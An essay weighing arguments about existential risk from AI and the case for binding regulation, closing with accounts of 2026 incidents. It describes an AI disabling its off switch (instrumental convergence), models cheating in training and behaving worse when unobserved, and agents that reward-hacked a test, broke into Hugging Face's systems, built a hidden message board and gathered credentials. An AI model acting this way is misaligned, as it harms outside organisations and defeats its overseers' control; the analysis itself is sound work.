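# Existential risk from AI and the case for binding institutions over voluntary commitments

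## The question and the reasoning behind it

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or another outcome that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Philosophers have listed advanced artificial intelligence among the possible sources of such a risk since the early 2000s, and some AI researchers share the worry. Companies have responded with safety promises, and governments with guidelines, declarations and some laws. Critics think the promises are far too weak for a danger of that size. Voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them", as the engineer Philippe Fauchet wrote in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (2026). Chesterman and Hall, who were both involved in the United Nations' advisory body on AI, accept in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026) that company commitments have a role but deny that they can replace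 public authority. On this view, managing the risk requires institutions with the power to compel compliance, such as regulators, courts, licensing authorities and treaty bodies.

### What makes a risk existential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global but "endurable", because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is global and "terminal", because it would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently cripple its potential. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three ways humanity's potential could be crippled without extinction: humanity might stagnate for ever, reach advanced technology in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and ruin things later. Ord's *The Precipice*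 (2020) has a simpler list of extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that humanity will inevitably end some day because of the laws of physics, so the catastrophe is ending early.

Bostrom explains why the boundary matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the mirror opposite, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years. Readers who give little weight to unborn generations may reject Parfit's ranking and still accept a practical point from Bostrom's earlier paper. Societies learned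 to manage car crashes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but an existential catastrophe would leave no chance to learn from the error and try again.

A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a risk of very large harm from which humanity could recover. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over 1 billion dollars in damage. That threshold is much lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since a single airliner crash could meet it. In United States federal law, *Title 6—Domestic Security* uses "existential risk" only for human extinction and "global catastrophic risk" for serious harm to civilisation on a global scale. Bostrom's permanent dystopia would therefore count as a global catastrophic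 risk but not an existential one.

So a rule written for fifty-death accidents may or may not help against extinction. It helps to the extent that the same failures lead to both, which is how Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, connects them. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research.)

### From guideline to treaty

The available instruments form a rough scale from voluntary to binding. A guideline states expected conduct, and anyone may ignore it. A promise comes from a named company, which can at least be embarrassed if it breaks it. In an industry code, several companies accept the same terms and may agree on someone to monitor them. A law imposes a duty on everyone it covers and penalises those who breach it. A licensing requirement forbids an activity until an authority approves it. A treaty binds states, which must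 then bind the companies on their territory. Lawyers call the guidelines, declarations and codes near the voluntary end "soft law".

A voluntary commitment can still be strong, because "voluntary" describes how a duty comes about, not how much difference it makes to conduct. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) treats hard law as a combination of three things: legal obligation, precise terms, and a third party with authority to apply them. An arrangement can have one without the others. For example, SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, had precise terms and constrained the United States and the Soviet Union fairly strongly, even when compliance was voluntary. Both kept to its terms for several years after the Reagan administration gave up on ratifying it, each on condition that the other did.

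Binding rules can also be weak. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a civil penalty of at most 1 million dollars per violation. *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises findings by Hoffman and colleagues that treaties outside trade and finance have often missed their aims, and that enforcement is the feature negotiators could most usefully change.

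### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument for binding institutions is really three claims in a row:

- The risk is credible.
- Voluntary measures do not reduce it enough.
- Binding institutions would do better, at an acceptable cost.

People who reject the conclusion often reject different parts of it. Some think AI will never threaten humanity's survival, but may still want strict laws against fraud or cyberattacks. Others accept the danger but expect companies to handle it, because they believe companies understand the systems best. Still others distrust the companies but distrust regulators even more.

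A risk can be credible without being probable. Bostrom compares the situation to a cave, which is unsafe to enter, even if it is empty, when you cannot tell whether a lion lives there. The claim requires a well-reasoned case that the chance is large enough, given the stakes, to justify the burdens of caution. Whether the evidence on AI supports such a case is a separate question.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence about how well the voluntary safety practices adopted by leading developers work over the long term. This does not show that the practices fail, but it does mean that relying on them is unproven, and any judgment of them has to rest largely on the companies' actual record.

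The claim about binding institutions is the one that advocates most often leave poorly supported. Chesterman and Hall argue that guardrails almost always cost less before a disaster than repairs do afterwards, which is plausible if the guardrails work. A fair comparison is between the promises companies actually make and the agencies states could actually build, which would have limited staff, move slowly and make mistakes.

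### Why a careful firm may still not wait

A competent, well-meaning firm can still take less care than society would choose. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield set out the main reasons as early as 2019 in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at the AI company OpenAI.

Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. When a car's brakes fail, the car can injure pedestrians as well as its driver, and the pedestrians had no say in the purchase. Future generations have even less recourse, since they can neither boycott a company nor sue it. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Bostrom made the converse point in 2002 that reducing existential risk is a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it, and that markets tend to supply too little of such goods.

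Courts can make a firm pay for harm it causes, but only up to the value of its assets. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000 and will act as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions in damage. In Shavell's model, when injurers are liable for any harm they cause, care rises with wealth, and those with few enough assets take no care.

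Using mid-2025 figures, Trout judged that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a bill of $20 billion, about the most that commercial insurers could cover, while startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout concluded that other distortions, such as the race for market share, mattered more than inability to pay. That seems right for disasters of that size, but no firm could be made to pay for an existential catastrophe, and no insurer will sell a policy against one.

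A hypothetical example shows how far a firm's incentives can differ from society's. Delaying a new model for extra testing would cost the firm $1 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. If the catastrophe would cost society $100 trillion, which is roughly a year of world output and surely too low a figure for extinction, the delay is worth $100 trillion × 0.0001 = $10 billion to society, ten times its cost. But the firm can lose only what it has. If its whole value is $1 trillion, the delay is worth $1 trillion × 0.0001 = $100 million to it, a tenth of the cost, so it does not wait.

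By the same calculation, a delay that costs a billion dollars is worthwhile for society if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.001 percentage points, but worthwhile for the firm only if it cuts the chance by more than 0.1 points. Society would choose any precaution that falls between these thresholds, and the firm would refuse it. The gap widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because society's losses grow while the firm's stay the same.

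If a rival does not wait, and its comparable model brings back nine-tenths of the risk that the delay removed, the delay is worth 1 billion dollars to society and 10 million to the firm. Even managers who counted everyone's losses as their own would only break even by waiting, before counting the customers lost to the rival. The table also includes a precaution that has a much larger effect and also costs 1 billion dollars.

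| Illustrative case | Fall in the chance of catastrophe | Worth to society | Worth to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect, no rival | 0.01 points | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Small effect, rival presses on | 0.001 points | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Large effect, no rival | 0.2 points | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Large effect, rival presses on | 0.02 points | $20 billion | $200 million |

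With the large effect, a firm on its own would wait, but a firm facing a careless rival would not. Both firms would be better off if they both waited and secured the full reduction, so a promise to wait can work as long as each believes the other. It stops working if going ahead while the other waits brings in more than about $800 million of extra business, because each firm then gains by breaking its word. With the small effect, the firms lose money even when both keep the agreement, so they have no profit motive to make one. Whether industry agreements can succeed therefore depends a good deal on which precautions they cover.

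The example depends on some shaky assumptions. Nobody can say that a given delay yields 0.01 points. The firm also cares only about money, an assumption that Askell and colleagues make for the sake of argument but call implausible, because the people who run companies would die in an extinction too. Being first may also matter less than the racers think. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers to a market often do better, since they can copy the leader's research and see the pitfalls.

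Competition does not always erode safety, either. In the economic model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), firms selling products based on someone else's language model compete partly on safety, and generally spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier of the language model may spend too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Developers of the most capable models are in the supplier's position, so this result is a reason to doubt that the market will discipline them, though Tsoy focuses on harms such as toxicity, misuse and misinformation.

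### What can make promises hold, and how states go wrong

Drug companies also race one another to market, but they rarely compete by skipping safety tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes this to regulators who reject unsafe products, massive liability and damage to a company's reputation. Defenders of voluntary measures can fairly cite reputation, as well as customers who pay more for a reliable product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliability as factors that can change the outcome of a race. But much of the drug industry's caution comes from law, so it is weak evidence for self-restraint. Buyers also have great difficulty judging how safe an AI system is.

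Staff also have leverage, because skilled people are scarce and can leave. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to quit unless he was reinstated. The episode shows that staff pressure can be strong, but also that staff may use it for ends other than caution.

According to Askell and colleagues, rivals can cooperate without compulsion when they trust one another, share large gains from cooperating and large losses from failing to, risk little if a partner cheats, and gain little by cheating themselves. Under those conditions, a law may add paperwork without improving cooperation.

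States make different errors. Regulators who cannot measure a risk will be too strict or too lax. Companies can move abroad, and a badly designed rule can discourage innovation or even increase the danger. An industry can also capture its regulator, gaining so much influence that the rules come to protect established firms from newcomers.

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) offers a way to weigh these failings. The choice between suing after the harm and regulating before it depends on who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible could pay, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run. For extreme AI risks, these factors favour different choices. Developers know far more than any regulator, which favours leaving decisions with them. But they could not pay for the worst outcomes, and perhaps nobody would be left to sue them, which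 favours acting beforehand. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally best, since each makes up for some of the other's defects.

### Four questions for every arrangement

Labels such as "voluntary" and "binding" therefore reveal little about what an arrangement does. Four questions are more informative, and each identifies a point where the firm in the example goes wrong.

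A firm that sets its own risk limit will tend to consider a loss of $1 trillion where society would consider a loss of $100 trillion.

**Who checks?** Verification means that someone other than the promiser looks, with enough access and skill to notice a breach.

With no rival, the firm is 900 million dollars better off if it breaches the requirement to wait, so an expected penalty below that sum would not change its decision. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, the fine has to exceed 1.8 billion dollars to deter it. Lost contracts or a ban on release could replace the fine.

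**Whom does the rule leave out?** One developer outside the rule, either in another country or unwilling to sign, can be the rival that brings back nine-tenths of the risk.

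## The argument that advanced AI could be an existential danger

The example of the cautious firm depends on the assumption that an AI system could cause an existential catastrophe. The best-known argument for this claim concerns loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. Other arguments are that people might use AI to build weapons or seize power permanently, or might gradually hand over so many decisions to it that they no longer govern themselves.

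### How people could lose control

The loss-of-control argument has four premises:

- Companies can and will build AI systems more capable than people.
- The aims of those systems may differ from what their makers intended.
- Whatever its aim, a capable system usually has reason to gain power and avoid correction.
- After a serious enough failure, people may not get a second chance.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, describes such systems in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it could be only a year or two away, though it could also take much longer. He argues that AI systems have improved predictably for a decade as companies added computing power, and that AI now writes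 much of Anthropic's code, which speeds up work on the next generation. The systems would have no bodies, but they could operate machines through a computer and have people carry out physical work for them, as many people already do for someone they have never met.

The aims of such a system could go wrong because developers train a model rather than writing its aims down as instructions. They adjust billions of internal numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and many different dispositions could earn the same score. Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it. In one experiment, Anthropic told its model Claude not to cheat in training exercises where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway, and then began to behave destructively in other ways. The destructive behaviour stopped when Anthropic instead invited Claude to cheat to help the company find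 flaws in its exercises.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that keeping power helps achieve most aims. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. If it disables the off switch, the effort this takes lowers the 90% to 85%, but nobody can interrupt the work. A system that simply picks the plan most likely to succeed will therefore disable the switch. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or selling shoes. To make the system leave the switch alone, its designers would have to make it value staying correctable more than a 13-point gain in its chance of success.

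Critics attack the example's assumption of a single-minded planner. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that the mathematical results in this area fall well short of showing that advanced systems would try to disempower humanity. Amodei also thinks that people who call disaster inevitable have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. Anthropic's research suggests that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from. Amodei has a looser worry, that training produces many strange behaviours, some of them will be coherent and persistent, and a fraction of those will be destructive. For example, a model might conclude from an argument about animal suffering that it should kill people, or act out the machine rebellions in the science fiction it was trained on. This argument is harder to refute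 than the one that assumes a single-minded planner, but it gives much less idea of how likely disaster is.

Unlike an ordinary software fault, a failure of this kind could be irreversible, because a system that had copied itself widely, hidden its activity and taken over machines that people depend on could prevent them from fixing it. One proposed safeguard is to have many AI systems keep one another in check. Amodei replies that these systems share training methods, and perhaps a few underlying models, so they may all fail in the same way at once. Testing before release can also miss bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its tests as tests, and when Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it treated the situation as real, it behaved worse. A developer might therefore see only good behaviour until a model is powerful enough for bad behaviour to succeed.

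The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave rough probabilities for the steps in a version of this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and acts strategically becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| Developers have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
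| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended and very damaging ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Assigning 80% to every step gives 26%, while assigning 50% gives less than 2%. Two careful people who differ moderately at each step can therefore reach estimates about seventeen times apart, which may explain much of the disagreement among experts.

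### Weapons, tyranny and slow displacement

The weapons argument is that AI could give the ability to cause mass destruction to people who already have the motive. At present, few people have both. Amodei notes that someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable career and a lot to lose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and considerable skill, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Amodei fears that AI could walk an average person through making a biological weapon. Even so, the survivors of an engineered pandemic could perhaps rebuild, as in Parfit's 99% war. Amodei's essay is mostly about mass death, and the claim that extinction would follow needs a separate argument.

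AI could also help a dictator or a company to take power and never give it up. Past tyrannies depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders, and on rulers who eventually died. A regime whose police and administrators were machines would have fewer of these weak points. If it lasted forever, it would be the unrecoverable dystopia on Ord's list. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Such a slide would not necessarily be permanent, since countries have recovered from authoritarian rule before.

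Gradual displacement does not require anyone to intend harm. As *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument, ordinary people have influence partly because economies, states and cultures need their labour, thinking and consent. Workers can strike, customers can go elsewhere and citizens can vote. If AI supplies the labour and the thinking, these checks may weaken, even if every firm and ministry had a sensible reason for adopting it. This is an awkward case for advocates of binding rules, because a law can punish a developer for ignoring a dangerous test result, but it is unclear what a law would forbid when millions of lawful decisions together cause the harm.

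### Who is worried, and how much

In 2023 hundreds of prominent people, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement was easy to sign because it included no probability estimate or policy proposal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a much more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers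 in the field.

The warnings became more severe in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

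Well-informed people's estimates of the risk differ enormously. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected estimates ranging from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to the AI pioneer Yann LeCun's view that such a disaster is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei's figure is 10% to 25% and Hinton's is 10% to 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that many such figures lack a time frame, and that "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or something else, so ranking them makes little sense.

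Quartz observed that Amodei's essay also advertises Anthropic, since he warns about a race that his company is helping to lead. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing from the more worried side, complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei dismisses people who fear worse outcomes without engaging with their arguments. Neither criticism settles whether Amodei is right about the risk.

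The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest thing to an official scientific view. Over 100 experts helped write it, with advisers nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. According to Scribner, the report concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. It also finds that experts disagree widely about how likely such scenarios are, according to Inside Privacy's summary.

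Surveys have also gathered the views of less prominent researchers. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 2,778 of them, or 15%, replied. It asked a random subset about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and 1,321 people answered (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Saeri and colleagues consulted 272 experts in three anonymous rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel in May and June 2026. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers to answer an open question about their greatest worry, and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

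| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Chance of more than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, if policies stay as they are | Mean 21.5% from dangerous capabilities, about 17% from misalignment |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
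| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |

Only the 2023 question comes close to measuring existential risk. The threshold in the 2025 study is so low that a single very destructive hurricane could meet it. Estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. For one that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, the median expert estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute was only 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. News reports that put the 21.5% figure beside warnings of extinction could seriously mislead readers.

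The 2023 result has its own critics. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part because he thought the questions presupposed that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. People worried about AI might also have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that the median was still 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. The last point is good evidence that campaigners did not dominate the responses, but it also means that many of the people behind the 5% had barely considered the question.

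The gap between the median and the mean shows that a minority gave very high figures. On a related question in the same survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Selection of respondents can push estimates much higher. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average estimate was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. In an earlier forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at about 0.4%.

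### What a 1% chance amounts to

The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. This figure is an average over a 99% chance that nobody dies and a 1% chance that everybody does, and it allows the risk to be compared with other dangers. A measure that lowered the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would save 8.2 million lives in expectation, more than most public health programmes could save.

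The 1% figure may not be meaningful. Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that such forecasts are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from past fires, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but people forecasting extinction by AI have neither past cases nor a comparable theory. They have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check their record on events that happen once or never.

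AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are rough, but replies that deciding to rush or regulate a technology already involves a guess about its dangers, even if nobody writes it down. This seems right, and it means that ignoring the risk is also a bet. But the argument supports less than some advocates want, because it does not show that 5% is a better estimate than 0.1%.

The exact probability of catastrophe often matters less than how much a policy reduces it. Suppose a set of rules would cost the world $100 billion, and society will pay $1 million to save a life, which is low by the standards of rich countries. To be worth their cost, the rules have to save 100,000 lives in expectation. If they halve the risk, they do so whenever the risk exceeds about 1 in 40,000, far below most of the estimates above. If they reduce the risk by only a thousandth of its size, the risk has to exceed 1.2%.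 A sceptic about regulation can therefore accept Hinton's estimate and still reject a particular law because it would reduce the risk too little.

Very small probabilities raise a different difficulty. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction amounts to about 8 expected deaths among people alive today, too few for anyone to reorganise an industry. Counting future people raises the expected loss to at least 10 million lives, based on Bostrom's estimate that the Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives. By this reasoning, anyone who can describe a large enough loss can justify almost any demand, however far-fetched the story. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary unarmed robber who promises an astronomical reward for the victim's wallet. One response is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, although any cut-off looks arbitrary.

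Pascal's mugging is a good objection to arguments that rest on one chance in a billion, but it has little force against a 1% chance. Few people would board an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing. Neil Thompson, a co-author of the 2025 expert study, says in University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the nuclear power and aviation industries would not tolerate risks as high as the experts' estimates. The comparison gives those estimates a little too much credit, because regulators in those industries can draw on decades of accident data and tested engineering models.

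Thorstad raises a subtler objection to counting future generations in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century. It would then survive another 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 centuries on average. Eliminating this century's risk, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before, raises the average to 5. If the risk is only 1% a century, the average rises from 99 centuries to 100, so the gain is one century in both cases. The gain is astronomical only if humanity gets through a short dangerous period and then becomes extremely safe for a very long time, and people who believe the risk is high need to show why that would happen. Thorstad's calculation seriously weakens claims about trillions of future lives, but it doesn't affect the 82 million, because those are people alive now.

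### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is the most developed alternative. They use "normal" to put AI in the same class as electricity, not to call it unimportant. They expect its effects to take decades, because building useful products with a new method takes much longer than inventing it, and changing how hospitals, courts and factories work takes longer still. Organisations adopt new tools slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and the law often requires them to.

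They also separate intelligence from power, arguing that a brilliant system can do little harm if its operators restrict what it can access, monitor it and can reliably stop it. Engineers have long experience of such controls. They doubt that a system would ruin the world by taking an instruction too literally, because one with so little common sense would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with major ones. To counter misuse, they want defences placed where attacks arrive. A request for a model to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but an email filter can catch the fraud when it arrives.

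Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue against restricting who may build powerful AI. Such restrictions become harder to enforce as costs fall, and if they work, they concentrate the technology in a few companies whose failure or corruption would affect everyone. They prefer to build resilience through better defences for critical systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protection, and wider access to AI for defenders. Most of these measures would be worth having even if the existential danger turned out not to be real, which is a considerable advantage because nobody can measure that danger.

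Resilience has a limit, though, because it relies on the trial and error that Bostrom ruled out for existential catastrophes. In biology, Amodei thinks attackers have a lasting advantage over defenders, so responding only after an attack could cost millions of lives. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that smaller disasters would probably come first and give warning, as some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents expected. Their reply depends on early failures being visible, and a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test might not show any.

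Resilience is also more compatible with binding rules than it sounds. Companies have little reason to publicise their own accidents, so a useful incident reporting system probably needs a legal duty to report. Narayanan and Kapoor chiefly oppose restrictions on access, such as a licensing scheme that only the largest companies could satisfy.

### The charge of neglecting present harms

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI safety field has put long-term, speculative risks ahead of immediate ones that affect some groups more than others. Their respondents most often named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and job losses (7%). They conclude that policymakers should work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about the future. Parliaments have limited time, and hearings about extinction take up time that could be spent on fraud or biased hiring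 software.

Their 3% figure is only weak support for this argument, however. A researcher who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is happening already, so the survey is compatible with the one from 2023. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a commentary on the results, acknowledges that the 3% figure is incomplete, because a larger group named the control or alignment of advanced AI. Malicious use, the most common worry, overlaps with the weapons argument. The surveys do show that many researchers do not share the fear of extinction and that most are optimistic. Of those who answered O'Donovan and colleagues, 87% thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks.

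### What the progress of 2026 changes

Rapid progress has badly weakened the objection that very capable AI is too remote to worry about. In a survey that began in April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for predictions of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The same experts still gave 2050 as their median date for affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk-based occupation. Opinion among researchers may also be shifting. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey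 in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

If highly capable AI and the incentives to deploy it are both treated as certain in Carlsmith's table, his total risk estimate rises from 5% to about 10%. Progress in capability alone cannot raise it further, because the rest depends on how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether people could contain a failure. Better scores on mathematics or programming tests provide little evidence about either.

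It has also become harder to dismiss experiments on misbehaving models as artificial traps, as critics once did. Claude's cheating arose in training exercises that Anthropic actually used, and by September 2026 Scribner could point to AI agents that had acted maliciously outside the laboratory. The argument that adoption will be slow still holds for hospitals and power grids but looks weaker for software, where Amodei says some of the best engineers he knows now leave almost all their coding to AI. Thorstad also argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that AI improving AI need not lead to explosive growth, because good ideas get harder to find and bottlenecks appear elsewhere. Faster coding does not refute this argument, since writing code is only one part of the research.

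Estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe are as unreliable as they were in 2023. Epoch AI found that people who were mostly right about how AI would score on research benchmarks in 2025 also tended to give high odds of disaster, but success at predicting next year's scores is weak evidence about extinction. Critics can fairly add that AI has become far more capable without causing anything close to an existential catastrophe. Those who are worried reply that a misaligned system would have no reason to resist until it could win. If so, years without a disaster are weak evidence for either side, and the better evidence is how current systems behave when they have an opportunity to break the rules.

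## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' computer systems during tests. (An agent is a model that works through a long task on a computer by itself.) Nobody had told the agents to attack those organisations, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep theirs off the internet.

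### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal data and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

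The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Most of the damage came from an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks got onto the internet and searched for the answers, which they guessed Hugging Face might have. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but many kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read that the grader also checked how they found it. The attacks were unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

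OpenAI had set the agents to work separately, but they built a shared message board and divided up the labour. One agent reasoned that it should not harm outside systems, then carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, while others drifted from their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This drift does not quite fit OpenAI's first statement, which described models fixed on a "narrow testing goal".

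OpenAI had missed earlier signs. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access later that month. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board. Their repairs happened to wipe it, but the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, about a week after the agents had got into Hugging Face.

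OpenAI had run the test without the safeguards it puts on its public products, and customers were not using the model chiefly responsible for the breach. OpenAI estimates that the setup used for ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff over a day before the breach. The second estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after it knew how the incident had unfolded.

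OpenAI allowed METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research to investigate. They published their own account on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz found the outside account far more alarming than OpenAI's, which he thought contained too little self-reflection about decisions and safety culture.

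### Anthropic's four cases, and Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic found six where Claude had broken into real systems belonging to three organisations. That is about 1 run in 23,500, but the total includes runs in which Claude may never have reached the internet, so the rate is a poor guide to how a model behaves once it has internet access. The review also missed a set of runs with internet access, and Anthropic found a fourth incident among them in August while gathering records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as bad.

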